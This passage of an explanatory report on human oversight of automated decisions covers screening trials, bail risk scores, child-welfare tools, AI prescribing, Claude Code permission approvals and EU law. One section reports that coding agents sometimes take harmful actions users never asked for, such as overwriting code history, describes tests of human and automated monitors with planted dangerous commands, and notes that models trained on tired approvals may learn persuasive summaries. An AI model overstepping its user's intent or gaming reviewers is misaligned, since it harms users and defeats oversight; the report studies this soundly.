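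The main weakness of PRAIM is that radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI. Some used the AI software to read the scans it had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the AI software at first lacked a convenient zoom. This left the comparison group with more than its share of cancers, and the researchers had to replace their planned analysis with one that corrected for the imbalance. The raw detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After correction they were 6.7 and 5.7, so more than half of the estimated gain depends on the statistical adjustment. The adjustment held up in several tests, but some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

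More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous. PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers, so MASAI is better evidence that the women benefit.

### Britain: AI as the second reader

In November 2026, researchers led by the universities of Cambridge and Warwick began a trial called EDITH to test whether AI can replace one of the two radiologists who read each breast cancer screening scan. The trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Zhang's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026), adds that at least one radiologist will still read every scan. The National Health Service will change its procedure only if reading with AI proves as safe and effective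 as current practice.

The trial could be large enough to settle what MASAI left open about interval cancers. If half the women get each arrangement and interval cancers are as common as in Sweden, each group would have about 600, compared with fewer than 100 in each MASAI group. The margin of error on the ratio between the two groups' interval-cancer rates would shrink from about 35% to about 12%. British women attend screening only every three years, which leaves more time for interval cancers to appear and should make the estimate even more precise.

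EDITH can therefore show whether the second radiologist is needed. It will leave the first one's contribution untested, for the same reason as MASAI.

Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations, in which sorting by AI could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Going from two readers to one for every scan saves at most 50%, so a 70% cut would leave many scans with no human reader. A trial could test whether the scans that look safest need a radiologist at all.

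### Judges and a risk score

Researchers eventually learn which screened women had cancer, but a judge's decision can prevent anyone from learning whether it was right. If a judge requires cash bail, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released without it.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, avoided part of this problem with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge there decides whether to release an arrested person without payment or require cash bail. An instrument called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge received this recommendation in about half of the 1,891 cases, chosen at random.

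Random assignment means that, on average, the same share of people in both groups would have stayed out of trouble if released. Suppose that share is 75 in every 100. Without the score, the judge releases 60 of those 75, so 15 face bail unnecessarily. With the score, the judge releases 62, so 13 do. The researchers can't observe the total of 75, but they can see that the judge released two more people who stayed out of trouble, so unnecessary bail must have fallen by two.

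The score made no significant difference to the share of wrong decisions. The judge paid some attention to it, departing from the recommendation in about 25% of cases when shown the score and 30% when not, but the changed decisions were not noticeably better.

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still estimate a range for how it would have performed. When the judge released someone for whom the algorithm had recommended bail, the researchers could see whether bail would have been unnecessary. They could not see this when the judge imposed bail against a recommendation of release, so they calculated the best and worst possible results for the algorithm. Even in the best case, the algorithm would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. Its overall error rate for new violent crime was also significantly higher.

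Which way of deciding is better still depends on how bad each mistake is. When the outcome was violent crime, the judge alone was better if unnecessary bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then committed such a crime. When the outcome was a missed court date, the judge alone was better only if unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as the missed date. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100, and the algorithm alone was not clearly better at any of them.

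This is better support for keeping a person than anything in the screening trials, because it compares people with the algorithm alone. But the algorithm is a fairly simple score, and its recommendation depends on a local formula that reflects how much risk the county will accept. A more lenient formula might have done better. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested one language model, Llama 3, on the same facts about each defendant and found it too harsh as well, but current models are far more capable. They describe their results as an illustration of the method, based on interim data. Their definition of a correct decision considers only what a defendant would do if released, not whether bail would have changed anything.

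Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 cases from a second trial of the same instrument, in four Utah counties. The judges were generally harsher than the score, the opposite of the first trial's result. They imposed cash bail despite a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see the score, and in 46.1% when they did. The Utah judges decided from written files, without a hearing, so they could not question the defendant or hear from a lawyer.

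Whether the score improved these decisions depends on how one weighs the possible harms. The more harmful one considers unnecessary bail, the stronger the case for showing judges the score. This analysis assumes that the researchers had all the information that influenced the judges, which is plausible for decisions made from files but impossible to prove. The two trials suggest that evidence from one court is a poor guide to another. When the Wisconsin judge departed from the recommendation, the decision was usually more lenient, while the Utah judges' departures were usually harsher.

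### Removing the physician in stages

Utah is also testing how to take people out of a medical decision. The state first allowed one company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. Then, in October 2026, it approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

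Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes how physician oversight decreases in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician is in the loop and approves every prescription. For the next 400, the physician reviews the AI's decisions only after it has made them. After that, the physician checks a weekly sample.

This is a sensible way to approach task complexity as a reason for keeping humans in the loop. The state can collect evidence on whether a physician is needed while one is still there to prevent harm. But it needs data on enough patients to reveal the harms that matter. If a harmful prescription occurs at a rate *r*, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* patients is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

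| True rate of harmful prescriptions | Chance of at least one in 100 patients | Chance of at least one in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The first 100 patients are enough to reveal an AI that is often wrong, and 500 are enough to reveal mistakes that affect one patient in 100. A harm that affects one in 1,000 would probably go unseen in both stages. If the physician finds no harmful prescriptions among 500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. The physician would have to review about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 harm at least once.

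These figures assume that the physician recognises every harmful prescription. If the physician notices only half of them, the chance of catching a one-in-1,000 harm among 500 patients falls from 39% to 22%. Some harms, such as a skin reaction weeks later, may not be visible during the review, so the company would also have to follow up with patients.

The weekly samples will add to the evidence slowly. If the physician checked 20 prescriptions a week, it would take nearly three years to reach 3,000. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with the company runs for only twelve months. The pilot also has no comparison group of patients whose prescriptions come from physicians alone. If the reviewers find five mistakes in 500 prescriptions, the pilot won't show whether physicians would have made two or ten.

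The state has limited the consequences in other ways. Creams and gels for acne are less likely to cause serious harm than most prescription drugs. The agreement also provides for outside auditors and forbids the company to disclaim legal liability for harm caused by the AI's output. With those limits, 500 patients may be a reasonable number for acne. But for a drug that causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000, the same schedule would have about a 95% chance of reaching its final stage without a fatal reaction.

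## Records of deployed systems: what reviewers do in practice

Many organisations record what a system recommended and what the reviewer then decided. But they rarely assign cases at random, so researchers have to find a chance event or a routine procedure that allows a fair comparison.

### A fault in a child-welfare tool

The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from an accident of this kind. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county investigates. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that turns administrative data, such as a family's earlier contact with welfare services, into a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's score for the risk of removal from home was 18 or more, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in". Workers could still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's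 approval.

The county later discovered that database queries had sometimes wrongly returned zero, which made some scores wrong. The tool could treat a family with a long history as if it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used data on 11,802 calls to compare the scores workers had seen with the ones they should have seen. Most pairs were equal or close, but some were far apart.

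Workers often did not follow a score that was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. When the correct score called for a mandatory investigation, they investigated about the same share of calls whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. They still paid some attention to the tool, since they investigated 71% of calls with a mandatory-level score after it was introduced, up from 58% before, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%.

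Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls labeled mandatory and 57% of those labeled mandatory by mistake, so they overrode 43% of the wrong labels but also about a third of all mandatory labels. Below the highest band of scores, there was no clear sign that they noticed inflated scores.

The corrected score is also a prediction, so a worker who agreed with it was not necessarily right. The outcomes of the investigations are more informative. Among the families a social worker visited whose displayed score was between 11 and 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score and for 15% of the others. The call workers had apparently picked out families who needed help. But nobody visited the families whose calls were turned down, so these figures can't show how many children in danger the workers missed.

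De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well because they had other sources of information. They heard the call, could look up the correct data in the county's own system, and had learned the job before the tool existed. This fits the theory that reviewers help when their errors are independent of the machine's. The result may not extend to workers who start after the tool is introduced, because they may never learn to read the raw data. Even experienced workers may not notice a mistake in a model whose inputs are correct. The study supports keeping a reviewer as protection against faults, but it doesn't show that a reviewer improves on a tool that works properly.

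Reviewers don't always resist when a tool changes. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a tool that advised immigration officers on whether to detain people. The paper reports that after the tool stopped recommending release in June 2017, officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone. The officers may have taken the change as a new policy, whereas the Allegheny workers saw scores that didn't match the family they were assessing.

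### Judges who override a risk score

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city overrode their algorithm far more often, in 12% of cases where it recommended release and 54% of cases where it recommended detention, or 18% overall. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges to find out whether these overrides improved decisions. The law required the judges to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

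A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, but this may reflect a preference for leniency rather than poor judgment. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. If a judge released 80 out of 100, the algorithm released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. The judge did better than the algorithm if fewer of the judge's 80 committed misconduct than of the algorithm's.

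As in the Wisconsin trial described earlier, nobody could observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Among defendants below a certain score, one judge might release 85% and another 95%. Angelova and colleagues looked at how misconduct in this group varied with the judges' release rates, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%.

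On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better if they had chosen their overrides by flipping a coin.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar defendants. They also had similar amounts of experience, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. Their better results seem to have come from how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the better judges put more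 weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, and the weaker ones on demographic factors such as race.

This qualifies the argument that people should stay in the loop because they know things the machine does not. All these judges had extra information, and most made worse decisions by using it. A court that wanted to keep only the best reviewers would also have trouble identifying them, because most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show who is good.

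In the Wisconsin trial, the judge did better than the algorithm, partly because the algorithm recommended bail too often. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which removed that advantage. The judges they studied also had little chance to learn anything in court, because they generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

Greater public scrutiny did not help in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), where judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Recommendations can also influence judges without giving them any information about the defendant. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a period when judges received recommendations in some cases and not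 in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%, and Albright suggests this may be because it made leniency less risky for the judge. Agreement between a judge and an algorithm is therefore weak evidence that the judge found the algorithm's reasoning convincing.

### Clerks who almost never override

Polish job centres are a common example of human review that rarely changes the result. From 2014 to 2019, they used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. A clerk entered the person's answers to a set of questions, the program calculated the profile, and the clerk could change it. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that clerks changed the profile in fewer than 1 case in 100. It pointed to clerks' lack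 of time, their fear of trouble with supervisors and their belief that the program was objective.

The low rate alone doesn't prove that the clerks failed. If the program had been right 99.5% of the time, good clerks would have changed very little. Such accuracy seems unlikely from a short questionnaire about something as complicated as a person's chances of finding work, but nobody had a list of correct profiles to check against. The rate may also understate how much the clerks intervened. A clerk who wanted a different profile could enter a different answer before the program calculated one, and this would not be recorded as an override.

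### People who approve an AI agent's commands

Programmers who use AI agents may face many requests for approval in a day. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software for the user. It originally asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts and warned that so many requests lead to approval fatigue.

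By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). About half of command-line users had also written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

As with the Polish clerks, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because nearly all the commands may be harmless. To measure how well people catch dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. An automated check, which uses another AI model to review each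 action, judged the same commands.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the automated check blocked 937, or 89%. The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed the same.

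The table also shows roughly how much a person would add to the automated check. If both had to approve each command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the check alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Someone who saw only a few doubtful commands might do much better than someone who saw every command, but the study did not test this.

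There are good reasons to doubt that 13.6% applies to ordinary users. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files. Each saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may already have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic also sells the product and published the results while making the automated check the default for most of its subscribers. Even so, to match the check, users working on their own projects would have to catch harmful commands more than six times as often as the testers did.

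The study also does not report false alarms, which matter because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. In the March tests, an earlier version of the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real, harmless actions, so its results did not come from blocking everything. It did worse on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, missing 17% of them, or about nine. Anthropic had collected some of these cases because an employee refused to allow the action, which shows that people do sometimes catch such actions in their own work.

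In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's history. The user knows what they meant, while even a more capable check would have to guess or ask. This supports the idea that reviewers can supply information the machine lacks, but it is an argument for asking people what they intend, which is different from asking them to inspect every command.

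Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work, and because another AI model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

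### From approving to interrupting

Users with more experience supervise agents differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, analysed how people used Claude Code before the automated check became the default. Those who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was over 40%. Over the same range of experience, however, interruptions became more common. New users stopped the agent in 5% of its turns, and experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.)

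In the terms used here, these users moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. Anthropic suggests that they were watching actively and had learned when to step in. That is plausible, but interruptions may have increased partly because an agent that never pauses for permission gives its user more occasion to interrupt. People who found the tool unhelpful had probably also stopped using it before their 750th session. The data don't show whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

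In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to give the agent missing technical context or correct it (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The agent also stopped itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Another Claude model sorted all these reasons into categories, so the percentages are approximate, but they suggest that people intervene largely to supply information.

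Watching agents also has limits. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. Employees have responded by building tools that show them what the agents are doing. This may be sensible, but what a person notices then depends on what the tool displays.

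### How overseeing wears down the overseer

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem she called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less the operator knows about the current situation. The machine then hands over control, or fails, in the rare and difficult cases that require the most skill and awareness.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer" in several ways. Repeated approvals can make people less attentive within a single session. Over months, people who no longer do the work themselves may lose the skill to judge it, and beginners may never acquire that skill. The overseer of a coding agent is usually also its user, who wants the work finished and so has an immediate reason to click "approve".

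Tired overseers could also make later models harder to oversee. If developers treat approval as a sign of success and train on it, a model may learn to produce the confident summaries that tired people accept. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this mechanism in their experiment on human feedback, although their evaluators were short of time rather than tired.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, and the February data on interruptions give it some support. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must follow as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns other kinds of automation or relies on people's own reports of losing concentration. It makes a good case that the problem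 is likely but doesn't measure how large it is.

The most discussed attempt to measure the loss of skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It studied four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Doctors then used the AI for only some examinations. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

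The fall was statistically significant, but AI may not have caused it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies at the clinics rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been overworked. The patients may also have differed, and there was no comparison group of doctors who had never used the AI. Three months also seems a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. They may instead have fallen into a habit, such as searching the screen less actively because they were used to the AI's markings. A habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but it would be just as bad for patients examined in the meantime.

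Breaks and shorter shifts may help with fatigue, but only regular practice without the machine can maintain a skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both, along with rotating reviewers between tasks and making sure they don't benefit from approving. They also suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the machine's, though this made little difference to final decisions in the earlier experiments on criminal cases and heart sounds.

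### Reviewing fewer and larger decisions

People seem to pay more attention when they review something larger than a single command. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes what the user will get before the work starts, so it is easier to have an opinion about. However, users may reject a plan simply because they want the work done another way, so the figure suggests that they read plans but doesn't show that they recognise dangerous ones.

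Reviewers can also pay attention to finished work. In an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026, a reviewer stopped a harmful code change during one of its tests. This shows that review can still prevent harm when a change has reached a human reader. But a single case can't show how often reviewers succeed, particularly as a harmful change that a reviewer accepts may never be reported.

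Mitchell and colleagues propose letting an agent complete a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all the changes together. Software can first check whatever doesn't need human judgment. In the benefits agency, an officer might approve a plan for handling a group of similar claims and then review the proposed accusations, instead of confirming each database search. The officer would make fewer decisions and have more time for each, though a mistake in the plan would affect every claim in the group.

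Even attentive experts may not judge independently. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, to analyse a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of several choices, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the analytical choices, the specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half felt that the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

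Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. But most of the specialists would presumably have chosen differently if the coin had landed the other way, so their approval is weak evidence of which option was better. An officer who spends an hour reading a well-argued plan may contribute no more to the decision than one who approves it in a minute.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

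Override rates don't show whether any of these arrangements works. The bail judges overrode their algorithm six times as often as users reject permission prompts, and on average made its results worse. An agency could learn more by planting known errors, as Anthropic did with its testers. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries and suggest treating a missed one as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training.

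Suppose the benefits agency adds 50 false accusations to its officers' queues over a few months, with a safeguard that stops them from reaching claimants. If the officers catch 20, their catch rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish useful review from the 5% rate of Anthropic's testers late in their sessions. Officers who knew about the planted errors might become more alert, which would bias the measurement but could improve the review.

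Planted errors measure only how many mistakes reviewers catch. To find out how many correct results reviewers wrongly change, the agency would have to reinvestigate a random sample of their overrides. To learn what the review adds overall, including any effect on how carefully the rest of the agency works, it would need a comparison group of cases that no officer reviews. The agency could reasonably skip review for some small corrections to payments, but doing so for accusations of fraud would be much harder to justify.

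## Why a person should answer for the outcome: arguments and law

Suppose the benefits agency accuses a woman of fraud because she did not answer its questionnaire, then learns she was in hospital at the time. People who say someone should be accountable for this may mean any of four things.

They may mean that someone should explain how the agency came to accuse her. They may mean that whoever was at fault should take the blame, and perhaps lose their job. Or they may mean that someone should repay her and compensate her for the harm, or that someone at the agency should have a strong reason to take care, so that the same thing doesn't happen to other claimants.

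An agency can provide some of these without the others. It could repay her the next morning without deciding who was at fault. It could dismiss the officer who approved the accusation, even though that officer can't explain why the model flagged her. The dismissal would still give other officers a reason to be careful.

Payment rarely depends on having a reviewer, because the agency has far more money than any of its officers. The law can also require payment when nobody was careless. For example, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a manufacturer may have to pay if a software defect injures someone. (The directive would not help this claimant, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not wrongly withheld benefits.) The accountability case for a human in the loop therefore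 rests mainly on explanation, blame and care.

### Are people owed a human judge?

Some people believe a person should make certain decisions even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Binns (2020) argued that justice means judging each person's case on its own merits. A model treats a claimant like earlier claimants with similar data, but something may matter in her case that never came up in theirs. Huq (2020) argued against a general right to a human decision and suggested that a right to a well-designed machine decision might serve people better. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) draws on both. He accepts that a general right may be unwise but thinks decisions that depend on ethics and context need human judgment.

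One difficulty is that officers differ. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, asks why the rightness of a decision should depend on which reviewer a person happens to get. Clyde thinks people really want communication from a human judge, meaning the chance to argue and to hear reasons they can dispute. If so, a hearing would provide this, but an officer who silently approves an accusation doesn't, even after reading the file carefully.

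Clyde concluded that high-risk settings should not use automated decisions until machines can deliberate with people. Language models can now hold a conversation of that kind, so anyone who still objects to machines acting as judges needs another reason. One possible reason is that a judge should know what it is like to be falsely accused.

### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument about blame starts from *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 paper by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow developed a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. Together, the two papers give this line of reasoning:

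1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and influence its behaviour.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, so its makers and operators can't fully predict it.
3. The machine can't be responsible either.
4. So there are some harms for which nobody is responsible.
5. Nobody should use a machine for a purpose as serious as killing unless someone can be responsible for the deaths.

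Sparrow considered whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine itself could be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's actions. The programmer may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong target, and a weapon that makes its own choices may do things that no programmer foresaw. The commanding officer ordered the attack but did not choose the target. Nobody can punish the machine, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical. Matthias thought that giving up learning machines was unrealistic, and that society would have to face the gap in responsibility.

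People who use this argument to support keeping a human in the loop add their own claim that requiring someone to approve each action makes that person responsible for it, which closes the gap.

A person can be responsible for a harm without being able to predict each case of it. A factory owner who removes the guard from a saw doesn't know which worker will lose a finger, but is still to blame when one does. Similarly, if tests show that 1% of the model's flags are wrong, the agency knows that acting on 10,000 flags will lead it to accuse about 100 innocent people. Whoever decided to act on the flags accepted those errors. This leaves a gap in responsibility only for kinds of harm that reasonable testing would not have revealed.

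How often such harms occur depends on the machine. Matthias was mainly worried about machines that keep learning while in use, so the version that does the damage may be one nobody tested. Many models stay fixed between updates, and their developers can test each version before releasing it. An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs is harder to test because it can encounter situations no tester thought of.

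The added step is the weakest part of the argument. The officer who has thirty seconds for each claim and no access to the evidence can reject an accusation but can't tell which ones to reject, and so doesn't meet Matthias's own condition for responsibility. Blaming the officer would be no fairer than blaming the programmer, who at least knew how the model worked. The responsibility gap would remain even though the agency had an officer's name on the form.

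### What would count as control

Diplomats and campaigners who debate autonomous weapons often call for "meaningful human control". The phrase is popular partly because it is vague. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions that give it a more exact meaning.

The first, which they call tracking, is that the system, by which they mean the people as well as the machine, should respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. A stay in hospital is a reason not to treat an unanswered questionnaire as a sign of fraud, so the agency's system tracks this reason only if it would have dropped the accusation because of the stay.

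The other condition, tracing, is that the outcome should lead back to at least one person involved in designing or running the system. That person has to understand both what the system can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

A reviewer who lacks time, information or authority fails one or both conditions:

| What the officer lacks | Would the hospital stay change the outcome? | Does the outcome trace back to the officer? |
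|---|---|---|
| Time | No, because the officer never finds out about it | Doubtful: the officer may know that the model makes mistakes, but has no chance to look for them |
| Information | No, because it isn't in the file | No, if the officer also doesn't know where the model tends to fail |
| Authority | No, because the officer finds out but has to let the accusation stand | No: it traces back to whoever withheld the authority |

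In all three cases, someone else may still be responsible for the outcome, such as the manager who set the thirty-second limit and knew how often the model was wrong. The claimant could then blame that person, but people who had been in hospital would still be wrongly accused.

The two conditions can be met without a reviewer. If the software checked hospital records before sending an accusation, and a manager who understood the software answered for the results, the agency would have more control in cases where those records matter than it gets from an officer who approves everything.

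The account doesn't settle which reasons are relevant, and claimants, taxpayers and ministers may disagree about them. A system can also respond to some reasons and not to others. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat control as a matter of degree, so their theory can show that one arrangement gives more control than another, but not how much control is enough.

### Decisions that no person made

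Since 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. In cases of contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

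The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, because a bank could have an employee click "approve" on each of the machine's decisions and then say that a human had made them. Official guidance from 2018, which Green cites, is meant to prevent this by requiring oversight to be meaningful and not "just a token gesture".

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made responsibility for automated decisions even harder to avoid. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. If the score had not counted as a decision, the applicant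 would have been unable to hold either company to account, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score and SCHUFA denied having decided anything.

By the same reasoning, if benefits officers nearly always accuse the people whom a model flags, the flag might count as the decision. But the ruling sets no threshold for reliance, so the agency can't tell from it how often its officers would have to disagree with the model. Green notes that guidance from European and British regulators treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the machine too often. A low override rate doesn't prove that the review is poor, though, and officers who overrode a very accurate model to satisfy the regulator would mostly be overturning correct results.

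The right to human intervention after the event has a different weakness. As Green points out, the person affected has to know about the right and ask to use it, and by then may already have gone weeks without money.

### What the AI Act requires of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is about what the overseer is able to do. It covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many of those used in hiring, credit, policing and public benefits. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who do this must be in a position to

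- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system,
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Most of this would suit a human on the loop as well as one in it. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do some of the worst damage.

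Of the conditions for meaningful control, Article 14 covers information and authority fairly well but doesn't mention time. An officer with good training, a stop button and thirty seconds per claim might meet most of its requirements. Its provision on automation bias is also weak, because people can be aware of a bias and still have it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that nobody has yet set a clear standard for when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias, and that testing for compliance will be complex.

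Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Penalties for breaking these duties fall on the companies and public bodies that build or use the system, so the Act doesn't penalise the reviewer for the machine's mistakes. Given these rules, McClune (2026) is partly unfair to complain, in *AI's human in the loop means you*, that nobody says exactly who the human in the loop is or how to enforce the duty.

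As of December 2026, the duties for high-risk systems do not yet bind anyone. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas of use, such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation's stated reasons are the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that are supposed to check compliance.

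If a company puts a system into use before the relevant date, the duties apply only once it makes significant changes to the design. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their older systems comply. A benefits agency that started using a fraud model today could therefore run it for more than three and a half years before Article 14 applied, if it didn't significantly change the design.

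### A clinician for every refusal

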